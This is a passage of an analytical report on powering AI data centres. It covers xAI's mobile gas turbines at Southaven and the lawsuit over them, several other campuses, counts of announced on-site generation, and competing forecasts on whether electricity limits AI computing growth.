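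On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) agreed that xAI could run turbines in the state without a permit, provided each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first turbines arrived on 1 August, less than five months after xAI bought the land in Memphis. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails between xAI, its consultant and the regulator.

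The number of turbines then grew for almost a year. The later counts come from SELC, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) and Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

| Date | Mobile turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 3 | about 50 MW |
| October 2025 | 18 | 354–400 MW |
| December 2025 | 27 | at least 495 MW |
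| March 2026 | about 33 | not established |
| May 2026 | 46 | not established |
| June 2026 | 57 | not established |
| July 2026 | 69 | not established |

Turbines on site were not always running. Thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 running. xAI's consultant said in December that all 18 worked and that the next nine would wait for pollution controls.

The 27 turbines averaged about 18 MW each. If the later ones were similar, all 69 could produce about 1.3 GW. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 in November 2026 also implies about 1.3 GW for the whole facility. The comparison is rough because xAI had started to retire turbines by then and the plant may also supply other buildings. In January 2026, Musk described Colossus 2 as an operational gigawatt cluster, but the turbines at Southaven could then supply only about half a gigawatt.

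xAI is also building a permanent plant at Southaven, with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. The NAACP's notice cites a permit application from July 2025, while SELC dates the application to January 2026, so xAI may have filed twice. The state's permit board approved it on 10 March 2026, as the Mississippi Free Press reported. Eight months would be quick for a major permit, and two would be extraordinary.

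The permanent turbines have been delayed, which xAI attributed to supply-chain problems when it updated MDEQ in July 2026. Court documents cited by Route Fifty give a completion date of early 2027, about a year and a half after xAI bought the site. The date xAI ordered the turbines is not established. xAI has kept buying equipment, and The Next Web reports that a SpaceX filing disclosed a further $2.8 billion of gas turbines. The company had also spent $697 million on Tesla batteries over two years. In July 2026 Musk bought a company that makes mobile turbines, according to Axios.

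Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes two of xAI's three Memphis-area data centres as entirely off-grid, but this may be out of date. On 29 November 2026 Musk said a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was giving Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. TVA had not given an amount or date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Two days later Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was in use. Focal News is a small local outlet, and the amount of power supplied is unconfirmed.

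If Musk is right, a large grid connection took nearly 21 months from the land purchase. The mobile turbines let xAI use the campus for about 16 of those months.

### The lawsuit over Southaven

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. It says the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major permit. In May, the NAACP asked the court to shut the turbines down while the case continued. Residents have brought a separate class action over noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes.

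In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown let the department join in October but denied its request to dismiss the suit, according to Lin (2026), *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines do not qualify for the mobile-source exemption, even though MDEQ had told xAI that they did (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling is a serious setback for xAI because its defence depends on that exemption.

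The ruling did not shut anything down. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that MDEQ replied that it is not a party to the case and the order does not bind it. Under a timetable from July, most of the mobile turbines must stop by April 2027 and the last by 14 July 2027. MDEQ is letting 13 of them run past the original 12-month limit, three by up to five months.

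The permanent plant is in a stronger legal position. On 9–10 November, the permit board heard a challenge to the plant's permit and upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The lawsuit over the mobile turbines continues, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled on the May request to shut them down. If a judgment takes another eight months, the last of those turbines should have stopped running by then.

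The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million. If the court treated 69 turbines as 69 violations, each lasting a year, the total would be about $3.1 billion. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and many of the turbines have been there for less than a year.

Other fines are too small to matter much to the company. State inspectors found in July 2026 that xAI had started work on about 30 acres in Southaven without storm-water permits. SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, while the data centre it plans on part of that land would cost $20 billion.

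### Stargate Abilene

At Abilene, gas turbines supplement a large grid connection. Lancium, which owns the site, had been planning a high-power campus there since 2021, at first for cryptocurrency mining. When AI developers arrived, much of the slow work on land and transmission was already under way.

Crusoe began construction in June 2024. Oracle, which runs the campus for OpenAI, was using the first building by September 2025, 15 months later. Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025 and planned to power them by mid-2026. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of 824 MW of IT power implies about 1.15 GW for the whole facility, close to the planned 1.2 GW. The campus therefore reached nearly full capacity within 29 months of the start of construction.

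The on-site gas plant has a planned capacity of 360.5 MW from ten small turbines, about 30% of what the campus needs. The dates of its final permit and first power are not established. Crusoe has also ordered 29 aeroderivative units from GE Vernova, totalling almost 1 GW, which it can send to whichever of its data centres needs them first.

The campus lost service for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Axios. Since cooling was partly to blame, the outages are only weak evidence about the reliability of on-site gas.

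### Meta's plants in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta has chosen small on-site generators for one campus and large utility plants for another. In New Albany, Ohio, the local utility stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because its lines were full. Meta signed a deal there with the pipeline company Williams for two gas plants of about 200 MW each. Williams announced the project in March 2025, Ohio's power siting board approved the first plant in June 2025, and both plants are due in the second half of 2026.

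If they opened on schedule, the plants took 16 to 21 months from the announcement. It is unclear whether both had reached full output by early December 2026, or when Williams ordered the generators. The design combines several models of small turbine with reciprocating engines, which complicates maintenance but probably let Williams buy whatever was available soonest. Williams also knows how to build gas connections, which are often the slowest part of building an on-site plant.

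Meta is relying on the utility Entergy to build the power plants for its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2024 Entergy asked state regulators to approve three combined-cycle plants totalling 2,262 MW. Meta announced the campus that December, and the regulators approved the plants in August 2025. Entergy plans to open two of them beside the campus in late 2028 and the third elsewhere in the state in late 2029.

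That is about 50 months from the application to the first two plants, the same as in Newell and colleagues' combined-cycle schedule. The third takes about a year longer. It is not established when Entergy secured its turbines, but it must have done so well before the regulators' decision in August 2025, because a buyer starting then would have struggled to get large turbines in time for 2028.

Entergy first estimated that the three plants would cost $3.2 billion, or about $1,400 per kilowatt, well below the $2,400 or more that developers now expect for a new combined-cycle plant. Ordering early may explain part of the difference, though the final cost could still rise. Meta agreed to pay for the power for 15 years, but the plants could run for 30 or more, and consumer groups worry about who would pay for them after Meta's contract ends.

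Meta wants more than 2 GW at Hyperion by 2030, so it can wait for large plants, which xAI could not do. Until those plants open, Entergy has to supply the campus from the rest of its system.

### Solar campuses

In June 2025 Crusoe and Redwood Materials, a battery recycling company, opened a small data centre in Nevada that runs on solar panels and used car batteries. Redwood built the microgrid in about four months. It can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh.

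The companies say the system has run 99.2% of the time, according to QOSHE's *Fast, modular, and solar-powered* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. At that rate, it would be without power for about 70 hours a year. The 99.2% figure covers a period that included a winter, and it slightly exceeds the 99% target in the main model by Newkirk and colleagues.

However, the microgrid was serving a much smaller load than it was built for. Crusoe started with four trailer-sized computing units and now plans to add 20 more without adding many panels. If all 24 units together use the full 12 MW, the first four used about 2 MW, and the batteries could have run them for more than 30 hours with no sun. The availability figure will be much better evidence of the microgrid's reliability once the other 20 units are running.

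A 1 GW campus would need the equivalent of more than 80 of these microgrids. The modular design would help, since crews could build many at once, but the Nevada site had advantages that a new campus would lack. Redwood already owned the land and had hundreds of used batteries waiting for recycling.

In November 2025, Google announced that it would build a data centre in Haskell County, Texas, beside a new solar and battery plant. The plant is probably the largest of its kind under construction for a data centre. Its developer, Intersect, was already working with Google on energy projects, and Google's parent company agreed to buy Intersect the following month. The plant's final capacity and the date it will start powering the data centre are unclear, so it isn't yet evidence of how fast solar can power a large campus.

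A project in Abu Dhabi is a closer match in size, although it will supply the public grid rather than a single campus. The state-owned developer Masdar announced it in January 2025, started construction that October and plans to finish in 2027, which would be about two to three years from announcement to full output. It will have 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a constant 1 GW. Both figures are somewhat higher than S&P Global's model implies for the same load in West Texas. Masdar had government backing and a large area of empty desert, so an American developer would probably take longer to get started.

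### New Carlisle, the campus on utility power

Amazon's New Carlisle campus gets its power from the grid through the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, and has no large power plant of its own. Amazon announced the project in April 2024, five months before construction began.

Epoch AI estimates that the campus reached 910 MW of IT power 18 months after construction began and 23 months after it was announced. That is at least as fast as Colossus 2, which had a similar amount by November 2026, 20 months after xAI bought the land. On-site generation therefore let xAI build quickly where the grid was not ready, but no faster than a developer with a good grid connection could.

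The comparison has a serious gap because the date when Amazon first asked the utility for power is not established. The two companies may have worked on the connection for a year or more before the announcement. The site is also close to existing high-voltage lines, and the utility already had large nuclear and coal plants and could buy more power from the PJM market.

Those resources won't be enough for many more campuses. Indiana Michigan Power expects its peak demand to rise from about 2.8 GW to more than 7 GW by around 2030, mostly because of data centres. In 2025 it agreed to buy an existing 870 MW gas plant in Ohio. The purchase helps the utility meet its own obligations quickly but adds no capacity to the region.

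### Project Jupiter, the campus that slipped

County commissioners in New Mexico approved up to $165 billion of bonds for Oracle's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter in September 2025. The developers first planned to use gas turbines but switched to fuel cells, which are easier to permit and quicker to install. Even with fuel cells, the campus still needed a new gas pipeline.

The state has refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the target date for gas has slipped by more than five months, to February 2027. Axios reported in July that the refusal could contribute to a delay of several years. The date of first power is not established.

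The campus had no fallback because its developers had planned to do without the grid. xAI could add grid power at Colossus 1 as it became available, and Crusoe had both gas turbines and a grid connection at Abilene. The delay also comes at a difficult time for Oracle, whose credit rating S&P Global Ratings recently cut to one step above junk because of its spending on data centres, including on-site power.

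### What made the fast projects fast

The table sets out the main dates. The starting points differ, so small differences between campuses mean little.

| Project | Start | First power | Progress or plan | Role of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Announcement, June 2024 | July 2024 | 150 MW of grid power by about May 2025 | Replaced many of the turbines |
| Colossus 2 | Land purchase, March 2025 | About August 2025 | 946 MW of IT power, November 2026 | Large link reported in November 2026 |
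| Abilene | Construction, June 2024 | By September 2025 | 824 MW of IT power, November 2026 | Main supply |
| Meta, Ohio | Announcement, March 2025 | Not established | 400 MW planned for late 2026 | Supplies other parts of the campus |
| Meta, Louisiana | Application, October 2024 | New plants due late 2028 | 2,262 MW planned by late 2029 | Carries all the power |
| Crusoe and Redwood | Construction, early 2025 | June 2025 | 12 MW | None |
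| New Carlisle | Construction, September 2024 | By October 2025 | 1,037 MW of IT power, November 2026 | Only supply |
| Project Jupiter | Bond approval, September 2025 | Not established | Gas due February 2027 | None planned |

Small generators made the biggest difference to the gas projects. xAI could start Colossus 2 with three turbines and keep adding more, while Entergy's first new plants in Louisiana are due to open about four years after it applied to build them. But small units help only if someone can supply them immediately. Many of xAI's came from Solaris, which rents out mobile turbines and had already ordered them from the manufacturers, so xAI in effect took over Solaris's places in the queue. The next customer has to wait for Solaris and its competitors to get more turbines.

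Existing infrastructure also saved time. The Colossus 1 site had been a factory, the Southaven site had been a power plant, and New Carlisle and Abilene were near strong parts of the grid. The United States has many old power plants and factories, but few have a gas supply and a grid connection large enough for several gigawatts. A developer who needs 5 GW may therefore have to split it among several sites.

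Lenient permitting mattered most at the two xAI sites. At Southaven the first turbines arrived seven months before the permanent plant got its permit. Without the exemption, xAI would have needed a permit for the mobile turbines too, so it probably gained about seven months. At Colossus 1 the turbines arrived about 13 months before the permit, but after 11 months the new substation was supplying 150 MW, so xAI probably gained at most 11 months. The October ruling has made this approach riskier.

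Meta's Ohio project suggests that a developer can move nearly as fast with approvals in place as without them. The state approved the first plant within a few months, and Williams could prepare the site and equipment in the meantime. An easy permit therefore helps most in the first year. After that, deliveries matter more. xAI's permanent turbines, for example, were late even though they had a permit.

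These methods become harder to use as campuses grow. A 5 GW campus would need about 270 turbines if they were the average size of the first ones in Southaven. With the same pollution controls, they could emit about 17,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it seems very unlikely that a regulator would exempt them from a permit. A cleaner plant would also need hundreds of catalysts.

SpaceX nevertheless plans to add much more computing capacity. It reported having 1.7 GW at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, say SpaceX has 3.6 GW under construction at several sites and is aiming for about 13 GW in 2027. They think the 2027 target is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW.

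SpaceX would need about 700 mobile turbines of the Southaven size to supply all 13 GW. GE Vernova shipped 16 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026, though other companies make similar machines. SpaceX will therefore need a lot of grid power or much larger generators to reach its target. The TVA connection should show early on whether the company can get a gigawatt from a utility as quickly as it installed its own turbines.

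### Failures are harder to find

Successful projects get far more attention than failed ones. A campus with 69 turbines appears in aerial photographs and court records, while a developer who could not get turbines may never announce a project. Epoch AI's database of campuses is also skewed towards successful projects.

Studying the campuses too early makes the bias worse. Suppose ten developers try to power their own campuses. Three succeed in 12 months, four take 36 months, and three give up. Anyone who studies the operating campuses after two years will see only the first three and conclude that on-site power takes a year. The average for the seven that eventually open is about 26 months.

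Projects can also fail for lack of a customer. Fermi America, which wants to build 11 GW of generation for a campus near Amarillo, Texas, had land and had bought turbines when its first prospective tenant withdrew in December 2025 from an agreement to contribute up to $150 million towards construction. xAI did not face this risk at the start, because it was building for itself, and neither did Amazon or Meta. A developer with no customer may be unable to order equipment as early as they did, even with the same site and engineers.

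## Project counts and forecasts: how much gets built, and whether power limits AI

One way to find the failures is to take a list of announced projects and see how many get built. In July 2026, a widely quoted list of American data centres with their own power plants had 59 sites with about 90 GW of planned generation, but only about 2 GW was running.

### How much announced on-site power exists

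The list comes from Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects and sells the data. According to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview went through hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, then checked the sites on satellite images.

| Status in mid-2026 | Share of the total | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.2% | about 2 GW |
| Under construction | 1.2% | about 1.1 GW |
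| Permitted | 36% | about 32 GW |
| Announced or in early planning | 60% | about 54 GW |

Developers announced 92% of this capacity after the start of 2025, so most of the projects are too new to be finished. But developers are announcing capacity much faster than they are building it. The February edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 sites and 56 GW, so developers added 34 GW of plans in about five months.

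xAI owns or rents about 1.5 GW of the 2 GW in operation. Much of that comes from the temporary turbines at Southaven, which have to stop by July 2027, so the operating total could fall for a while if xAI's permanent plant is late.

The construction figure looks too low. Two projects in New Albany, Ohio, make up 736 MW of it, and xAI's permanent plant would add another 1.2 GW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* mentions foundations already laid for many more turbines at xAI's sites, so Cleanview seems to define construction strictly. BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 GW under construction in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). BloombergNEF's list is global and includes 114 GW planned at 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States. It relies on permits, news reports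 and announcements, and may include sites where work has started only on the data centre. Both firms count about 2 GW in operation.

It is harder to tell how many developers have bought generators. Thomas found permits for more than 8.8 GW of equipment from Caterpillar and its gas turbine subsidiary, Solar Turbines, and gives Caterpillar a 33% market share. If that share is by capacity, Cleanview has identified a manufacturer for about 27 GW, less than a third of the total. Even where the manufacturer is known, a permit can list machines that nobody has ordered. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) quotes an application for Project Jupiter that named two turbine models "depending on availability for purchase".

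The 90 GW includes many campuses that will also use the grid. Axios reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, counts only 12 projects, totalling 10.6 GW, where on-site power is the main supply.

Thomas expects about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The top of that range assumes every project with a signed tenant opens on time, which would mean finishing about 10 GW in 2027. The lower half of the range is more likely because so little is under construction in mid-2026, although developers who already have engines on order could still start and finish in time.

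### Where the claim about half of 2026's data centres came from

The popular claim that developers have delayed or cancelled nearly half of the American data centres due in 2026 started as a forecast for the whole world. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published on 24 February by the research firm Sightline Climate, tracked 777 data centres larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

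Wang judged that 30–50% of the 16 GW would probably be late. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed, and she told Latitude Media that 2026 projects faced worse shortages of labour and equipment. Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations.

On 1 April, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. About 12 GW was due to open in 2026, but only a third of it was under construction, according to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*. For 2027, 6.3 GW out of 21.5 GW was under construction. Other outlets then made stronger claims about delays and cancellations. A Tom's Hardware article says in its text that close to half of the projects "are projected to be" late or cancelled, but its headline says they "have been". NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* later described nearly half of the 12 GW as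 "already facing delays or cancellations".

Even the original forecast allowed for a record year. If half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, which Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) calls a record. But 8 GW is hard to reconcile with Sightline's own figure of 5 GW under construction. Developers would have had to start and finish another 3 GW in ten months, unless that figure was too low.

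Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that far more was under construction. Using satellite images, they counted over 5 GW in the United States for the two largest hyperscalers alone. They also argue that Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value. For example, the developer of a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, planned to open only 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates had the whole campus opening that year. Measured against such an estimate, 1.2 GW appears delayed when at most 50 MW is late.

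SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for data centres that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent. A stable forecast may still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells this one to investors. It also leaves out projects the firm considers unlikely, so delays to those projects can't affect it. Sightline's figures are therefore more useful for judging how far to trust an announcement, while SemiAnalysis's forecast is more useful for estimating how much computing capacity will open. The totals for 2026 will be a fairer test of both.

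CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 33% of 241 GW of disclosed data centre capacity under active development. The other 67% may be early plans for later years, so it is not a delay rate either.

### How many of the delays were about power

Sightline attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but its published summary does not break down the delayed capacity by cause. Developers had not disclosed how a quarter of the projects due in 2026 would get electricity.

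The causes of delay are hard to separate, even in individual cases. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 and had about 25 MW running that December. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the early delays to late suppliers and slow installation of cooling equipment. Since then, the main problem has become power. The campus has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant, and most of the computing capacity that Nebius has sold to Microsoft there depends on that plant. Core Scientific blamed delays at its campus in Denton, Texas, on permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips.

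Local opposition is also a large cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that time. McKinsey's *Powering AI* says that community action postponed 4 GW of projects in the same quarter. Outright cancellations are much rarer. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had identified four by February, and another four projects that were unlikely to go ahead.

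Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that opposition mostly stops projects that exist only on paper. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Developers also continue to propose new projects. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026.

### Delay and cost at a single site

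People who say that power limits AI may mean that it delays particular campuses, makes computing more expensive, or holds down the total amount of computing. They often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Power almost certainly delays some sites. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the reports of delay are exaggerated, but they still give 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. They also expect Project Jupiter to get its first power in 2029, two years later than Oracle told investors. Epoch AI also accepts that power delays some sites, since Ostrovsky describes grid connections as the bottleneck that pushed AI companies towards on-site gas.

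S&P Global estimates that on-site power, including spare generators and microgrid equipment, costs at least twice what a utility typically charges a large customer. If the utility charged $70 per MWh, a 1 GW campus using 6,100 GWh a year would pay about $430 million a year more for on-site power at twice that price. Thomas puts the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing at $10–12 billion a year, so the extra cost would be about 4% of revenue. Most of that revenue has to pay for chips and buildings, but paying double for electricity still makes sense if the campus can open a year earlier.

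### Whether power limits total computing

The main disagreement is over whether power limits AI. CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 80 GW of data centres could open in the United States by 2030, and says the biggest risk to that forecast is that the power industry may not be able to supply them.

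CSIS bases its case on how much each type of plant contributes when demand peaks. The country's generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But wind and solar farms replaced coal plants, and PJM counts only 13% of a solar farm's capacity towards meeting peak demand, compared with 78% for gas and 84% for coal. After adjusting for this, CSIS finds that national capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. By these ratings, a new 1 GW campus needs about 1.3 GW of new gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar.

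New gas plants alone would not cover the 80 GW of growth. CSIS gives two estimates of the gas capacity that could open by 2030: nearly 30 GW and more than 70 GW. At PJM's rating for gas plants, even 70 GW counts as only 55 GW. Batteries, solar and existing plants would have to supply the rest.

Epoch AI took the opposite view in its December 2025 article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, thinks that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues, and that supply will "probably" keep up. The main reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies can afford fast but expensive options. They can install gas turbines quickly (as xAI did), add solar and batteries, or split a training run across several sites.

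CSIS says the country has effectively no spare capacity, while Ostrovsky cites the Duke study's figure of 76 GW. Both can be true, because CSIS is describing the annual peak and the Duke figure applies to the rest of the year. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI companies will accept interruptions to their power. McKinsey says they have shown little willingness to, because computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already accept interruptions if it were easy. But McKinsey also thinks companies may take "some power" over "no power", and the new connection services in PJM and SPP offer them that choice.

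Paying more also helps one company more than it helps the whole industry. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site equipment commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out companies with less money. Manufacturers take two or three years to expand, and until then a buyer who moves up the queue pushes someone else down. High prices do bring some extra supply, such as rebuilt aircraft engines and older turbine designs.

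### McKinsey's shortfall

McKinsey's estimate for 2030 falls between these positions. It adds up the figures for each state, using

shortfall = growth in demand + plants that retire − spare capacity today − new plants already committed.

Demand grows by about 120 GW, and coal and older gas plants with 50–75 GW of capacity retire. The grid has about 40 GW of spare firm capacity and companies have committed to build about 100 GW, which leaves a shortfall of 30–55 GW.

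The shortfall depends heavily on plant retirements. If no plants closed, the same figures would give a surplus of 20 GW. CSIS notes that utilities are already postponing coal closures, which makes the next few years easier but leaves more old plants to replace in the 2030s. McKinsey thinks these extensions will help but probably won't be enough. If a third of the committed plants opened after 2030, however, the shortfall would grow by more than 30 GW.

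McKinsey also assumes that 84 GW of new computing equipment needs about 120 GW of power, a ratio of about 1.4. If the ratio were 1.2, the figure Epoch AI uses for hyperscalers, the equipment would need about 100 GW and the shortfall would be roughly 10–35 GW.

A national surplus of electricity would still leave some data centres without power, because spare power in one state may be of no use in another. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* argues that faster connections, easier permits and better use of existing lines could materially expand the supply by 2030, but only if policymakers act quickly.

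Even a real shortfall would slow the growth of computing without stopping it, because chips keep getting more efficient:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computation per watt.

Epoch AI estimates that computation per watt rises by about 40% a year. At that rate, AI computing grows by a factor of 2.8 each year if the power available to it doubles annually, and still doubles if power grows by only 50%.

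There is no clear sign so far that growth in AI computing power is slowing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity in 2025 and expected more than 10 GW in 2027. Epoch AI also projects another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic. Computing may still be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models for users grows 3.4 times a year, while demand grows roughly tenfold. But a shortage of chips or memory could cause this scarcity just as a shortage of power could.

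A large stock of chips that companies own but can't switch on would be evidence that power is the limit. CSIS says that hyperscalers were in this position in 2025, but the claim is weak without a count of the idle chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called AI a power-limited industry, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked what would most speed up the supply of computing, answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. These companies see the problem first-hand, but they also benefit if governments speed up permits and grid connections.

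### Whether demand is overstated

Some sceptics think the power will not be needed. McKinsey found that requests for large grid connections total nine times its forecast of new demand by 2030. Even the projects that are contracted or likely to go ahead within a year total twice the forecast. When the utility AEP Ohio introduced stricter terms for large customers, requests fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW.

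The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the off-grid capacity will never be built. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, is more worried about plants that do get built but can't meet their reliability targets. He compares these "Dark Gigawatts" to the unused fibre-optic cable left over from the dotcom boom. In response to the fibre comparison, McKinsey argues that other customers could use the power plants and lines if AI companies did not, especially as old coal plants close. That is reasonable for plants on the grid, but an off-grid plant in the desert with no transmission line would be much harder to reuse.

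The International Energy Agency projects that worldwide data centre demand could roughly double by 2030, according to Knowledge Problem, while McKinsey expects American demand to more than triple, from about 37 GW of computing equipment to 121 GW. If American demand only doubled, the shortfall McKinsey projects would become a surplus of roughly 12–37 GW.

However, the agency's figure covers the whole world, and American demand could grow faster than the average. A low forecast may also reflect obstacles to building data centres rather than less demand for computing. McKinsey's slowest scenario, for example, assumes that limited supplies, regulation and public concern hold data centres back.

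## How far ahead a developer must plan

A developer has to order generators and apply for a grid connection before anyone knows which demand forecast is right. Bye wrote in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that technology companies that planned three to five years ahead could avoid the wait for transmission lines by building power plants on site. In recent contracts, some companies have committed about that early, occasionally before they had a site or a customer.

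### What companies now buy in advance

In January 2025 the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced they had reserved seven of GE Vernova's large turbines for data centres. Chapman (2025), in *Chevron will help build power plants to tackle the ‘biggest energy challenge’*, reported that the companies planned up to 4 GW of capacity, with the first power by the end of 2027, but had not chosen any sites. In March 2025 Chevron's chief executive said deliveries should begin in 2026, according to S&P Global.

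In June 2026, 17 months after Chevron announced the reservation, Microsoft agreed to buy power from it for 20 years from a 2.67 GW plant in West Texas. Large GE Vernova turbines will supply most of the plant's power. Chevron (2026) now expects first power in 2028 and plans to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026. The plant will not connect to the grid at first, according to *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026).

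Microsoft should therefore get its first power 18 to 30 months after signing. If it had ordered large turbines itself when it signed, it would probably have waited until 2032. Instead, it in effect bought Chevron's place in the queue. The project takes three to four years when counted from Chevron's reservation.

| Buyer and supplier | Date | Capacity | Price | Promised delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
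| Chevron, from GE Vernova | January 2025 | Up to 4 GW | Not disclosed | Turbines from 2026 |
| Crusoe, from Boom Supersonic | December 2025 | 1.21 GW | About $1.25 billion | From 2027 |
| American Electric Power, from Bloom Energy | January 2026 | About 0.9 GW | $2.65 billion | Not established |
| Atlas Energy Solutions, from Caterpillar | By early 2026 | About 1.4 GW | $840 million | Through 2029 |
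| SpaceX, from an unnamed supplier | April 2026 | Not disclosed | About $2 billion | Not established |
| Microsoft, from Chevron | June 2026 | 2.67 GW | 20-year contract | First power in 2028 |

American Electric Power, a large utility group, agreed in November 2024 to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom but ordered only 100 MW at first. It ordered most of the rest 14 months later.

Atlas, an oilfield supplier that is moving into power, is paying about $600 per kilowatt under its agreement with Caterpillar. Crusoe's turbines cost over $1,000 per kilowatt and the fuel cells about $2,900. These prices cover different amounts of equipment, so they can't be used to tell which finished plant would be cheapest.

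Power Magazine also describes a $2.4 billion contract for 1.2 GW of gas-fired boilers and steam turbines for the data centre company Applied Digital, with an option to double it. Boilers burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant, but they avoid the queue for gas turbines.

An early order can still arrive late if the supplier is waiting for parts. Boom Supersonic's turbines need separate generators, and the company has ordered 31 from Baker Hughes for delivery between mid-2026 and 2028, so some of Crusoe's units may not be ready until 2028. Boom Supersonic (2026) announced its first complete turbine core only in October and expects to ship its first single-crystal parts in 2027.

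SpaceX has spread its purchases over several years. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* reports that on 30 April 2026 the company agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, after committing to buy $925 million of turbines through 2029. At Boom's price per kilowatt, the combined $2.9 billion would buy almost 3 GW.

Technology companies also buy energy developers. In December 2025, Google's parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion, plus debt, for Intersect. The deal included staff, sites and several gigawatts of projects at different stages. Buying a developer can save years of land and permit work, but only on sites where the developer has already done that work.

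Payments for grid upgrades usually come later, because the utility doesn't know the cost until it finishes its study. Seven hyperscalers have signed the White House pledge to cover the full cost of the upgrades they need. At Buckeye's estimate for Virginia of $1,200 per kilowatt, upgrades for a 1 GW campus would cost $1.2 billion.

### Working backwards from an opening date

The latest a developer can safely order a piece of equipment is

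last safe date = opening date − time from delivery to full power − lead time.

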